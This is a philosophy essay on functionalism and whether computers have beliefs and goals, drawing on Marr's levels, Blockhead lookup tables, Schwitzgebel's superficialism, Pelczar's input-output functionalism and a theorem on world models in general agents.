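# Functional levels and the attribution of beliefs and goals to computers

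## What is a functional level of description?

Functionalism is the view in the philosophy of mind that a state counts as a belief, a desire or a pain because of the role it plays in the system that has it. What the state is made of matters only insofar as it allows the state to play that role. The view took shape in the 1960s, when philosophers began to compare minds with computing machines, and it does not rule out in advance that a computer has beliefs. But the same activity in a computer can be described in more or less detail, as answering a question, searching a list, copying numbers between registers or switching billions of transistors. A functional level of description keeps some of this causal organisation and leaves out the rest. How much it keeps is its grain, and a finer grain keeps more. Anyone who says that a machine believes something or has a goal has chosen a grain, usually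 without saying so.

### Functionalism and the views it replaced

In *What Is Functionalism?*, the philosopher Ned Block (2007) frames the dispute as a question about what all pains have in common that makes them pains. Behaviourists answer that it is something about behaviour, identity theorists that it is a physical property, and functionalists that it is a causal role. One can ask the same question about all beliefs that it will rain.

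Behaviourists such as Gilbert Ryle held that to attribute a mental state to someone is to say how that person is disposed to act. Believing that it will rain would then be a matter of reaching for umbrellas and raincoats. But no belief leads to any action by itself. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) is Gene, who believes that it is going to rain and leaves his umbrella at home, because he enjoys singing in the rain. One can patch the definition with "unless he likes getting wet", but liking is another mental state, and behaviourists had promised to do without those. Hilary Putnam added a more drastic case in 1963: a community of perfect actors who feel pain and yet have every behavioural disposition of people who feel none. Perfect pretenders are the mirror image. If both are possible, then no disposition to behave is either necessary or sufficient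 for pain. (Whether there could be an equally perfect pretender about belief is less obvious.)

The identity theory, by contrast, is too restrictive. If pain is a type of brain state, such as the firing of C-fibres, then nothing without C-fibres can be in pain. Putnam objected that the same physical state would have to occur in mammals, reptiles and octopuses, and in no possible creature that feels nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* compares diamonds with mousetraps. A diamond has to be carbon with a certain lattice, whereas a mousetrap can be wood and spring, glue or poison, as long as it catches mice. Functionalists think mental states are more like mousetraps, because different physical states can play the same part. Philosophers call this multiple realisability.

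A machine table is the easiest place to see what it means for a state to play a part. It lists rules of the form "if the machine is in state S and receives input I, it emits output O and goes into state S′". Block's example is a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. In state S1, a dime brings out a Coke, while a nickel brings out nothing and moves the machine into S2. In S2, another nickel brings out a Coke and returns the machine to S1. These transitions completely define S1 and S2. Block says that calling S1 a desire for ten cents and S2 a desire for five gives a crude picture of early functionalism, but adds that no functionalist thinks a Coke machine desires anything. The early functionalist claim was about far more complex tables.

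A machine-table state is a state of the whole machine, however, and a person has many beliefs and desires at the same time. Most functionalists therefore use a device that David Lewis built on work by Frank Ramsey. Take a psychological theory T that relates mental states s₁, …, sₙ to one another and to inputs and outputs. Replace each name of a mental state with a variable. Then define:

y has mental state *i* if and only if ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ [T(x₁, …, xₙ) and y has xᵢ].

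Block illustrates this with a deliberately silly theory in which pin pricks cause pain, pain causes worry and loud noises, and worry causes a wrinkled brow. On this theory, being in pain means having a state x₁ that is caused by pin pricks and causes both loud noises and another state, x₂, which causes a wrinkled brow. The definition contains no mental words, and it defines pain and worry together, which is how functionalists avoid the problem of Gene's umbrella. Functionalists disagree about which theory should take the place of T, and this method of definition does not settle the question.

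A mental state's functional role is its pattern of causes and effects. The physical or computational state that plays the role in a particular system is its realiser. In Block's example from car engines, "valve-lifter" names a role, and a camshaft is one kind of thing that fills it. Functionalists disagree about which is the mental state. Role functionalists say that pain is the property of having some state that plays the pain role. Realiser functionalists say that pain is whatever plays that role, perhaps C-fibre firing in humans and something else in octopuses. They can more easily explain how pain makes someone wince, since on their view pain is the neural event that causes the wince, but they have to give up the idea that a human and an octopus in pain are in the same state. Block thinks the two camps are closer than they look. Even Lewis, who identified pain with a brain state, agreed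 that the role is what pains have in common, just as 37 can be the winning number without being what winning numbers have in common. On both views, whether a computer has a belief depends on whether something in it plays that belief's role.

### Belief, desire and direction of fit

Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, which are states directed at a content that a "that" clause can express, as when Galileo believes that the earth moves or Pia hopes that it will rain. The attitude and the proposition can vary independently. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out that this matters for AI, because a system that represents a war as having broken out is in a very different condition from one that has a war as its goal, although the content is the same. Chalmers also observes that people already use milder words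 for machines, such as "model" instead of "belief" and "goal" instead of "desire".

Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from desires by direction of fit. A belief is false if it doesn't fit the world, while a desire is unsatisfied until the world fits it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* compares beliefs to assertions and desires to commands. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, retell Elizabeth Anscombe's anecdote about a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word. But if butter is on both lists and margarine is in the basket, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought and the detective's is in what he wrote. Sobel and Copp think direction of fit fails to explain the difference between belief and desire, but the anecdote still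 shows that reading a list is not enough to tell which kind it is. One also has to know what produced it and how people use it.

### What, how and in what material

Something that realises a role at one level can be defined by its own role at a lower level. For example, a register in a processor realises a variable in a program, but "register" is also a functional term, and many arrangements of transistors can serve as one. The phrase "its role in the system" therefore doesn't specify a level, so we need some way to distinguish the levels.

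The best-known scheme comes from the neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982). Marr described information-processing devices at three levels: what the device computes and why, which representation and algorithm it uses, and how the hardware carries out the algorithm. He called the first level "computational", which is confusing because that level ignores how the computing happens.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán et al., 2026) explains Marr's levels using the example of sorting a list of names. The task is to put any list in alphabetical order. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merge sort splits the list into small pieces, sorts them and merges them in order. Both produce the same output for every list, but for a thousand names bubble sort can need 499,500 comparisons, while merge sort needs fewer than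 10,000. Their intermediate states also differ. After one pass of bubble sort, the alphabetically last name is at the end of the list, whereas a half-finished merge sort consists of short sorted runs. Either algorithm can run as Python code on a laptop or be carried out by a person with index cards.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, and he insisted that a phenomenon be explained at the right one. Afterimages are explained mainly by the eye's physical mechanism. The Necker cube, a line drawing that flips between two three-dimensional readings, is hard to explain without mentioning those readings. Marr also noted that algorithms for the same task tend to fail differently under strain, which is how he and Tomaso Poggio discovered that their first model of stereo vision did not use the brain's algorithm.

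The number of levels need not be three. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had counted four, with a separate level for the mechanisms that implement an algorithm, as distinct from the hardware that realises them. The philosopher Ron McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, objects that the number of levels of organisation in a system is an empirical matter, since a computer can run one program inside another several layers deep. He also objects that Marr runs together two changes of viewpoint, a change of grain, in which a description breaks components into smaller ones, and a change of context, in which it considers how a component connects to its surroundings. The same air valve in a carburettor, described at the same grain, is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. A number in a computer's memory may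 likewise be an instruction at one point in a program and data at another. This matters for belief and desire because, as Anscombe's lists suggest, the difference between them may lie in how a state connects to its surroundings, which examining the state alone in finer detail would not reveal.

### Levels as groupings of states

The philosopher Christian List (2019) gives an exact account of levels in *Levels*. He starts from a set of possibilities, which here can be all the physical states that a machine might be in. Treating some of them as equivalent divides the set into classes that do not overlap, and each way of dividing it is a level of grain. *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality* (List 2022) explains that the concepts available at a level let us distinguish possibilities in different classes, but not possibilities within the same class. A grouping that ignores the machine's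 causal organisation is not a functional level. Groupings also cannot always be ranked from low to high. For example, we can group a laptop's physical states by which program it is running or by how much heat it gives off, and neither grouping refines the other.

Chandaria and colleagues put Marr's levels into this form. Let P be the set of physical states, A the set of algorithmic states and F the set of input-output functions. Two maps connect them:

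g: P → A  and  h: A → F.

Both g and h are many-to-one. In older five-volt logic chips, for example, any voltage below 0.8 volts counts as a 0, so g sends a memory cell at 0.1 volts and one at 0.3 volts to the same algorithmic state. Likewise, h sends bubble sort and merge sort to the same function from lists to lists. For h to make sense, an algorithmic state has to include the program and the data it currently stores, because it takes both to determine what the machine will do with each possible input from then on.

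One kind of property supervenes on another if there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. Mental properties supervene on physical ones if any two people who differ mentally must also differ physically. In terms of the maps, this means only that if p = p′, then g(p) = g(p′) and h(g(p)) = h(g(p′)), so the physical state fixes every state above it. The reverse does not hold because of multiple realisability, since two different physical states can map to the same algorithmic state.

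Chandaria and colleagues caution that although many physical states can realise an algorithm, it does not follow that any material could. The maps also do not show which phenomena depend on which level. A simulated calculator really adds, because adding needs only what g preserves, but a simulated hurricane does not make anything wet. The critical level of a phenomenon is the coarsest level that still keeps everything it depends on. Chandaria and colleagues apply this idea to consciousness, using a hierarchy of five levels instead of Marr's three, but we can also ask about the critical level of a belief or a goal.

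### Which differences may one ignore?

Functionalism alone does not settle whether a computer has beliefs and desires, because someone must first specify the relevant functional role. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes this point about language agents, which are systems that wrap a language model in memory, planning and action routines. The usefulness of the vocabulary is not enough either. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) contains the claim that we may understand an AI system better through its "beliefs" and "goals" than by unpacking its algorithms. That may be so, but a description can be useful because it is true or because it is a convenient summary.

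The proposed tests differ in which systems they let us treat as the same. A behavioural test attributes mental states using only actual and possible inputs and outputs. Under this test, two machines with the same input-output function have the same beliefs and goals, and we may ignore every difference that h discards.

A structural test requires the internal architecture or the material to resemble that of humans or other organisms. It lets us ignore much less detail, though how much less depends on the version. A silicon system could pass a test that requires human-like memory systems, but not one that requires living cells. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) contrasts "structural" models in AI, whose architecture and processes must correspond closely to natural ones, with "functional" models, which match the output of natural cognition by any mechanism. This use of "functional"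 is closer to the behavioural test than to anything in Lewis, which may confuse readers who move between philosophy and AI.

A mid-level account requires certain internal roles but not human-like architecture or material. Under such an account, we can ignore what the machine is made of and many details of its algorithms, but not everything between input and output. It groups states more finely than the map F does and usually more coarsely than the map A. A great many groupings fit this description, so "mid-level" names a family of accounts, and anyone who proposes one needs to explain why it keeps the roles it does.

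### Three controllers for one robot

A hypothetical robot patrols a corridor with five bays, numbered 1 to 5. One bay holds a battery charger, which the staff sometimes move. Once a second, the sensors send a signal that indicates which bay the robot is in, whether its battery is low, and whether the charger is in that bay, so there are 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 possible signals. The controller responds to each signal with "left", "right" or "stay", and a run lasts a hundred seconds. Three different controllers can do this job, and by stipulation they give the same output after every possible sequence of signals.

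The *table controller* keeps a record of all the signals since the start of the run. Each second it adds the new signal to the record, finds the row of a stored table that matches the whole record, and outputs the move written there. It is a smaller version of Blockhead, an imagined machine that behaves like a person by looking up every response. The table needs more than 10¹³⁰ rows to cover every sequence of up to a hundred signals, so nobody will ever build it.

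The *register controller* stores two bay numbers, one in a charger register and one in a target register. The charger register starts at 1 and the target register at 5. Each second it goes through these steps:

- If the charger is in the robot's bay, write that bay's number into the charger register. If the charger register names the robot's bay and there is no charger there, change it to the next bay (after 5 comes 1).
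- If the battery is low, copy the charger register into the target register. If the battery is not low and the robot has reached its target, set the target to bay 5, or to bay 1 if the robot is already in bay 5.
- Output "right" if the target is a higher number than the robot's bay, "left" if it is lower, "stay" if they are equal.

Suppose the robot is in bay 3 with a low battery and the charger register holds 2, but someone has moved the charger to bay 4. The target register changes to 2 and the robot goes left. Bay 2 is empty, so both registers change to 3 and the robot goes right. Bay 3 is also empty, so both registers change to 4 and the robot goes right again, finds the charger and stays. The two registers hold the same number throughout, but they differ in what changes them and in what the controller does with them.

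The *network controller* is a recurrent neural network, one that feeds part of its activity back into itself and so carries something over from each second to the next. Engineers trained it on recordings of the register controller until its moves matched, and then froze its weights. (No test could confirm the match on every sequence, which is why the example has to stipulate it.)

The map h sends all three controllers to the same input-output function, although what they store from one second to the next is very different. One keeps a growing record of signals, one keeps two small numbers, and one keeps a pattern of activity across many units. The map g leaves further freedom in each case. For example, the register program could run on a chip or on relays, or a clerk could carry it out with two slips of paper. Very little is known about the network's algorithm. Its activity must vary in some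 way with what the register controller would have stored about the charger, or its moves would eventually diverge from that controller's. There could be one distinct pattern for each bay, or the information could be spread across activity that also depends on the battery, the direction of the patrol and much else. Nobody has yet examined the network's internal activity to find out.

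## Is the right behaviour enough for belief and desire?

Someone watching the patrol robot from the corridor will never find out which of the three controllers is driving it. Several philosophers think belief and desire depend only on what a system does and would do, so this watcher could still learn everything about what the robot believes and wants. Others mostly agree, but think conscious experience also matters, or require that whatever produces the behaviour be inside the robot.

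### Belief by interpretation

Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a way of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the thing ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. Suppose the robot last saw the charger in bay 2 and its battery is now low. The predictor would say that the robot wants to recharge and believes the charger is in bay 2, so it will go there, even if the staff have since moved the charger to bay 4. On Dennett's view, any system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted this way has beliefs and desires.

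Donald Davidson held a related view, and philosophers call this family of views interpretationism. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, explains that for interpretationists only behaviour and environment determine what a thing believes, and brain states matter only through their effects on these. On this view, a figure of solid balsa wood that always acted like someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous would find them hideous. The case of Gene and his umbrella is not a problem for interpretationists, because they assign beliefs and desires together. They would attribute the same beliefs and desires to all three controllers.

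In *What does it mean to have a mind?*, the blogger pauldfr calls beliefs attributed on behaviour alone "as-if" beliefs, and compares them to saying that a car doesn't want to start. A functional belief, by contrast, is an identifiable state that carries information and helps to explain what the system does. In a comment under the post, one of the philosopher Harvey Lederman's co-authors rejects the "as-if" label. The commenter argues that tectonic plates exist if they belong to the best theory of the geological data. Likewise, if the data of psychology are behaviour, and the best theory of an agent's behaviour mentions beliefs, then the agent really has beliefs, whether or not it has structured representations inside it.

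But geologists also use seismic waves that have travelled through the earth's interior. If those had shown no plates, plate tectonics would have been in doubt however well it fitted the coastlines. Similarly, a psychologist who can examine the inside of the controller needs a reason to ignore what is there.

### Schwitzgebel's wider surface

Schwitzgebel offers a reason with superficialism, his view that belief depends on readily observed facts and not on deep ones such as neural states and low-level architecture. On this view, believing that plaid dungarees are hideous means being disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted on seeing them and to think less of a friend's taste for buying them. He compares belief to extraversion. Something in an extravert's brain produces the sociable behaviour, but anyone with the same dispositions would be just as extraverted, whatever their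 brain was like.

Schwitzgebel's argument is about what we want the word "belief" for. Suppose Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, while Jordan has all the same dispositions but a very different architecture, so purists say he only "schmelieves" it. We would soon want a word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, and that word would be more useful than either "schmelieve" or the purists' "believe". Schwitzgebel thinks what they have in common is what we meant, or should have meant, by "believe" all along.

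That seems right for choosing a birthday present, but people who build or repair machines have other interests. If the robot keeps driving to an empty bay, an engineer can correct the register controller by changing one number, while the table controller might need changes to an enormous number of rows. Similarly, doctors use the word "fever" for something flu and malaria share, but they still need the word "malaria".

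Schwitzgebel also counts conscious experience as part of the surface, so he does not think behaviour alone is enough for belief. In his view, a system that behaves perfectly but feels nothing is at best an in-between case of a believer. He therefore introduces belief* for machines, which does not require experience. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it says so when asked, relies on it when relevant, rarely denies it, draws the obvious consequences and does not change its answer without new evidence. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and changed its answer to cobalt. Schwitzgebel concluded that models of that time had no stable belief* on such matters, although they came close to it on common knowledge like the capital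 of France.

He also imagines a nursing robot that returns to the drawer where it left the pills yesterday, although someone has since moved them. We would naturally say that the robot believes the pills are still there. The patrol robot passes a simple version of the same test when it drives to bay 2, whichever of the three controllers it has. Its belief* is very thin, though, because it can use the information only to drive.

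Even without the experience requirement, superficialism is not purely a behavioural test. Schwitzgebel holds that the dispositions that make up a belief include dispositions to enter other cognitive states, such as further beliefs that follow from the first. He hopes to define all these states together by Ramsey's method, leaving only behaviour, experience and a network of placeholders. But something must still fill the placeholders, and it is not obvious that a lookup table could.

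### Pelczar's two arguments

Michael Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* (2026), arranges views about the mind on a scale from liberal to conservative. Behaviourism is at the liberal end. Input-output functionalism, which Pelczar defends, is next. It holds that systems with the same input-output properties have the same mental states, whatever happens between input and output. What he calls mainstream functionalism is more conservative, and holds that a system could match a thinker's input-output properties and have no mind. Organicism, at the conservative end, is the view that only a biological organism can have a mind like ours.

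In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson give an example on which the two most liberal views disagree. Jane behaves normally, but only because distant puppeteers control her. A behaviourist might say she has a mind, but an input-output functionalist will not, since most of what connects her inputs to her outputs lies outside her.

Pelczar first gives a causal argument. He calls behaviour "mindlike" if we normally take it as evidence of mental features:

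- C1. Our cognitive features are the ones primarily responsible for our mindlike behaviour and dispositions.
- C2. The features primarily responsible for these are input-output features of our brains.
- C3. So our cognitive features are input-output features of our brains.

"Primarily responsible" means that the features typically cause the behaviour immediately and sustain the dispositions directly. Pelczar calls C2 uncontroversial and C1 a platitude. It is a platitude that beliefs cause behaviour, but Gene's belief that it will rain leads him to leave his umbrella at home only through his fondness for singing in the rain and perhaps a decision at the door, and all of this happens some way upstream of the neurons that move his arm. If "directly" allows for these steps, C1 is plausible, but states between input and output may then be responsible in the same sense, so C2 is no longer uncontroversial.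 If "directly" rules these steps out, C1 is no longer a platitude.

His second argument is evolutionary:

- E1. What our brains mainly evolved to have are cognitive properties.
- E2. What our brains mainly evolved to have are the properties by which they give our bodies advantageous dispositions to behave.
- E3. So our cognitive properties are the ones by which our brains do this.
- E4. The properties by which our brains do this are their input-output properties.
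- E5. So our cognitive properties are input-output properties.

The idea is that natural selection favours a wiring scheme mainly for the behaviour it produces. Two schemes that gave an animal the same dispositions would serve its genes equally well, apart from differences in things like durability and energy use. Pelczar rightly expects E1 to meet the most resistance. Wings evolved because they generate lift, but a wing is the structure of bone and feather that generates it. Memory may likewise have evolved because animals that act on what they saw yesterday leave more offspring, but it could still be the thing inside them that makes this possible.

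Pelczar concedes that neither argument rules out locating beliefs in the wiring, but argues that his opponents must give a reason to think the wiring is necessary. He thinks none of the reasons they have given is any good.

Pelczar's position also makes it harder to tell whether a computer has beliefs. He counts only the input-output properties that a brain has in itself, at its sensory and motor neurons, regardless of the body around it. Suppose surgeons reconnect a sane man's brain to his body so that the body behaves insanely. Pelczar says the man has not gone mad, because his brain is unchanged. But if behaviour in the outside world doesn't identify a belief, something else has to, and Pelczar admits that he has no obvious answer to why a given input-output property is a belief. We have to start with our own brains and attribute beliefs to whatever has similar enough inputs and outputs.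 A controller that receives one of twenty signals and returns one of three moves is so unlike a brain that his view doesn't settle whether it has beliefs.

### The table and its size

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block had offered a reason to care about a system's internal workings. He attacks the idea that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is just a capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. The usual objections to behaviourism don't work against this idea. Someone can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how something without intelligence could pretend to be intelligent, perfectly and in every possible conversation.

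Block's answer was a machine that works from a list. McDermott (2013) describes it in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. The programmers write down every possible one-hour conversation in which the machine's side is sensible. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that remark, picks one and types the next line from it. After the judge's second remark, it looks for conversations that match the whole exchange so far, and so on for the hour. In another version, the programmers prepare a branching tree with one sensible reply to each thing the judge might say. Block concluded that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster and that all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers.

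McDermott adds that the table has to store timing as well as text. A person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a machine that answered both equally quickly would be recognisable as a machine.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson extend the table from conversation to a whole life. For a man called Jones, it lists every combination of light, pressure and other inputs that could reach the surface of his body, what he would do in response, every input that could come next, and so on for 150 years. Jones's Blockhead twin carries this table on a chip. In Pelczar's version, a set of numbered spreadsheets replaces the brain. The machine looks up the current input in the first column of the open sheet, produces the output in the second column, and opens the sheet whose number is in the third. It needs many sheets because a machine with only one would always respond to the same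 input in the same way, and so could never learn.

The size of such a table is easy to work out. If there are *n* possible inputs at each step, there are *n*ᵏ possible histories after *k* steps, and the table needs an entry for each of them. A table that covers every step up to *t* therefore has

n + n² + … + nᵗ = (nᵗ⁺¹ − n) / (n − 1)

entries. With 10 possible inputs and 20 steps, the last step alone needs 10²⁰ entries, and the whole table has 111,111,111,111,111,111,110. A computer that filled in a million of them every second would need about 3.5 million years. Each further step makes the table about ten times larger. Conversation is far worse. If a remark can be 500 characters long, as McDermott allows, and a keyboard offers 100 characters, there are already at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible opening remarks.

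### Why impossibility is not an answer

Jones's twin can be a counterexample to behaviourism even though nobody will ever build it and it may well be contrary to the laws of nature. The behaviourist claims that the right behaviour is enough for belief, whatever produces it, and that claim can fail in a case that will never occur. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare the twin to Twin Earth, an imaginary planet with a liquid that resembles water but isn't water. Philosophers use Twin Earth to test ideas about what water is, even though nobody can go there.

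Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson reply to doubts about intuitions on such remote cases by arguing that we have the same intuition about ordinary ones. Someone who asks an expert for every move may play good chess without understanding the game, and someone who can find a square root only by looking it up in a table doesn't fully understand what a square root is.

The problem also arises for machines that we could build. A table controller that has to run for only three seconds needs 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 rows, which would fit on any memory card. During those three seconds, it makes the same moves as the register controller. If the register controller represents where the charger is and the table does not, then two real machines can behave identically over that time but differ in what they represent. A defender of behavioural tests can fairly reply that three seconds of driving is too little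 behaviour to show belief in either machine, but this reply does not depend on whether the table could exist.

It does matter that the table could not exist if we ask what behaviour is evidence for. Copeland and Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, argue that Turing needed only the claim that, in the actual world, any machine that does well in his test thinks. A table too large to exist is not a counterexample to that claim. Behaviour can be excellent evidence of belief even if belief consists in something else.

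### The wrong kind of cause

If Jones's twin has no beliefs, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson look for the reason in how its earlier states are related to its later ones. The reason can't be that its responses are fixed in advance, because if determinism is true, so are everyone's. At any moment one node of the tree is active, a node being a list of possible inputs with a response to each. What has happened so far determines which node is active, but not what the node contains, which was fixed when the machine was made. They compare this to a recipe for roast duck that ends by telling the cook to turn to another recipe for the sauce. The first recipe determines which page comes next, but it has no effect on what is written there.

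A thinker's later states depend on earlier ones in a richer way. Part of what makes a state the belief that if P then Q is that it tends, together with the belief that P, to cause the belief that Q. If a brain scientist used a probe to give someone the crucial thought in a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unproved claim about prime numbers, the proof would not be a sign of the person's intelligence. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think all of this belongs to our everyday understanding of belief, so they conclude that Blockhead refutes input-output functionalism but not commonsense functionalism, which takes the roles of mental states from everyday beliefs about the mind.

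Pelczar replies that Blockhead's later dispositions do depend on its earlier states, because which sheet is open now depends on which sheets were open before and what inputs came in. The only objection left, he thinks, is that someone wrote down the possible responses beforehand. He then imagines a demon who knew everything and, before Pelczar was born, wrote down in a notebook every way in which his brain might ever respond. If the notebook were never used, it obviously wouldn't deprive him of a mind. Next he supposes that his brain cannot move itself from one state to the next. Instead, at each moment the demon puts it into a state described in the notebook, choosing the page according to the brain's previous states and its current input. Many early modern philosophers thought that God brings about all change in roughly this way. Pelczar says that he would still have all his beliefs and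 desires, and that his brain would not differ from Blockhead's in any way that matters.

But the demon does to Pelczar at every moment what the brain scientist does once with the probe, so anyone who agrees with Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson about the probe may hesitate to say that Pelczar's thinking would be his own. The demon's notebook also describes whole brain states, including their internal structure, whereas Blockhead's sheets contain only inputs, outputs and the number of the next sheet. Even if someone can still have beliefs when a demon causes their brain states, a system with no internal structure may not have any.

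The patrol robot helps show what each side has right. Suppose a technician changes the charger register from 2 to 4. When the battery is low, the robot will go to bay 4, and it will keep using the new number until it sees something that corrects it. If she rewrote a row in the table controller, she would change only one move after one exact history. But if she added a false sighting of the charger in bay 4 to the record of past signals, the robot would go to bay 4. So Pelczar is right that the table controller's later moves depend on an earlier state, and that this state carries information about the charger.

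The table's moves still have no common source. The robot should head for bay 4 after a vast number of histories, and a different row sends it there after each one. In the register controller, the same register is responsible every time. Writing the rows in advance makes no difference, because engineers could also write the register controller as a table, with a row for each combination of charger register, target register and signal. That table would have only 5 × 5 × 20 = 500 rows, all written in advance, and the charger register would still play the same role.

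The same disagreement comes up over inference. On one account that Pelczar considers, someone infers Q from some premises if he believes Q in all nearby possible situations in which he believes the premises. Blockhead can satisfy this, because its programmers made sure the right dispositions occur together. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson also require the earlier beliefs to produce the later one. Blockhead doesn't meet this requirement, because if a programmer deleted every entry on the open sheet that reflects the premises, the entries on the next sheet that reflect the conclusion would still be there.

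Pelczar's demon example therefore answers the objection that Blockhead's responses were written in advance, but not the objection that they lack a common source. Pelczar can still insist that belief doesn't require a common source, and nothing in the example proves him wrong. He then has to accept, as he does, that a set of spreadsheets could have a mind indistinguishable from the reader's. The causal and evolutionary arguments are too weak to make that conclusion easy to accept.

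Pelczar has a better reply to some critics' charge that Blockhead is unintelligent because it relies on an absurdly wasteful search. He says that warm-blooded animals use more energy than cold-blooded ones to control their temperature, but they still control it. Perhaps Blockhead thinks, but very inefficiently. Our own brains are less efficient than some possible brains that could do the same work, and this doesn't make us unintelligent.

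McDermott defends the table in a different way. If cognitive science one day produces a program that models a human mind, a programmer could generate the table by applying standard transformations to that program, and nobody would have to invent any replies. The table would be an "optimized" version of the model, so we should grant the table whatever mental states we grant the model. This answers Block's remark that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers. But an optimisation only has to preserve a program's results, and it may remove the process that produced them. Many compilers, for example, replace "6 × 7" in a program with "42", so the finished program no longer does that multiplication. The two sides disagree about whether an optimisation could remove believing in the same way.

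### Who is a mainstream functionalist?

Pelczar describes mainstream functionalism as the view that a mind depends on detailed, neuron-level processing throughout the brain. Very few of the philosophers he discusses need to accept this. He counts Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson as mainstream, but they call the neuronal level "ridiculously fine-grained" when they discuss the China brain, in which the people of China simulate a brain neuron by neuron. They also reject the most popular version of psychofunctionalism, which takes its roles from scientific psychology, because it would imply that beings with better internal processors than ours have no minds. Pelczar also counts Schwitzgebel as mainstream, though only for his views on consciousness, and Schwitzgebel's account of belief leaves out neural states.

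These authors think a system could match our input-output properties and lack a mind. That view is compatible with requiring every neuron's contribution or only that beliefs and desires cause one another in familiar ways. Pelczar counts Lewis among the input-output functionalists, but Lewis defined mental states partly by their effects on one another, which seems to require more than the right inputs and outputs.

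Block's position in 1981 was also moderate. He imagined Martians who behave just as we do, trade with us and write for our journals, but turn out to have very different psychological mechanisms. He thought denying that they are intelligent would be crude chauvinism. Blockhead is supposed to show that some internal processes are not good enough for intelligence, but many others could still be.

Pelczar's "double-switching" argument illustrates why the grouping matters. Suppose part X of your brain is in one state when you believe P and in another when you believe not-P, and you now believe not-P. Surgeons switch X to the first state and at the same time rewire its connections so that the switch makes no difference to the rest of your brain. Pelczar says you haven't changed your mind. He compares X to a rod that spins a magnet. If the rod comes loose, turning it no longer generates a field.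 But a functionalist who defines belief by a few causal roles can agree with Pelczar, because after the rewiring X's new state does what its old state did. The case is an objection only to the view that the state of X is enough for the belief however X is connected.

### Does rich behaviour guarantee an inner model?

Defenders of behavioural tests may have a better reply to Blockhead. They can say that in practice nothing could behave richly enough without being organised in the right way. This is partly right. A record of a hundred signals takes up only 433 bits, so even a small controller could store its whole history, but it could not store a separate answer for each of more than 10¹³⁰ possible histories. Any controller that people can build must therefore work out its moves from a limited stock of rules, each of which covers a great many histories. But we can't infer from this which rules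 it uses. It might store the charger's location in a register, search back through its record every second for the last sighting, or never represent the location separately from the battery's state and the patrol's direction.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that seems to support a stronger conclusion. They consider an agent in an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other. The agent has at least two actions available and sees the full state, and the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent's policy is a fixed rule that maps the history so far and a goal to an action.

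Goals can be sequences, such as reaching bay 5 and then bay 1, or choices between sequences. The length of the longest sequence is the goal's depth. The theorem assumes that for every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If *n* is greater than 1, the policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

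|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For example, if an action works half the time and the agent has δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at depth 51 and about 0.0105 at depth 5,001.

In the proof, we recover the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it pursues. Suppose we want to know how often a sticky door opens when the robot pushes it. We give the robot a goal it can achieve by having the door open either at most three times in ten pushes or more than three times, and we set up the task so that its first move shows which option it is pursuing. Then we repeat this with four, five and so on in place of three. A competent robot will switch options near the true expected number of openings, so we can estimate the probability from the number at which it switches.

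This requires long-term goals, since Richens and colleagues also prove that one can infer nothing about the transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes. For agents with longer horizons, the method seems to work even when the assumptions fail. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Although every agent failed completely at some goals, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

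The theorem does not establish that the recovered model is an internal state in the functionalist's sense, which is a state that inputs affect and that in turn affects other states and outputs. The method uses only the policy, so two systems with the same policy yield the same model. A table that listed the action a competent agent would take for every history and goal would yield just as good a world model as the agent. Similarly, one can work out roughly where a country's towns lie from a table of the driving times between them, although the table contains no map. Richens and colleagues say they have shown that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it, for planning or anything else.

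The theorem avoids a weakness of attributing beliefs and preferences merely because they fit an agent's behaviour. Some beliefs and preferences would make sense of even a purely random policy, but acting at random requires no knowledge of the world. The theorem concerns agents that succeed, and it recovers how their environment really works.

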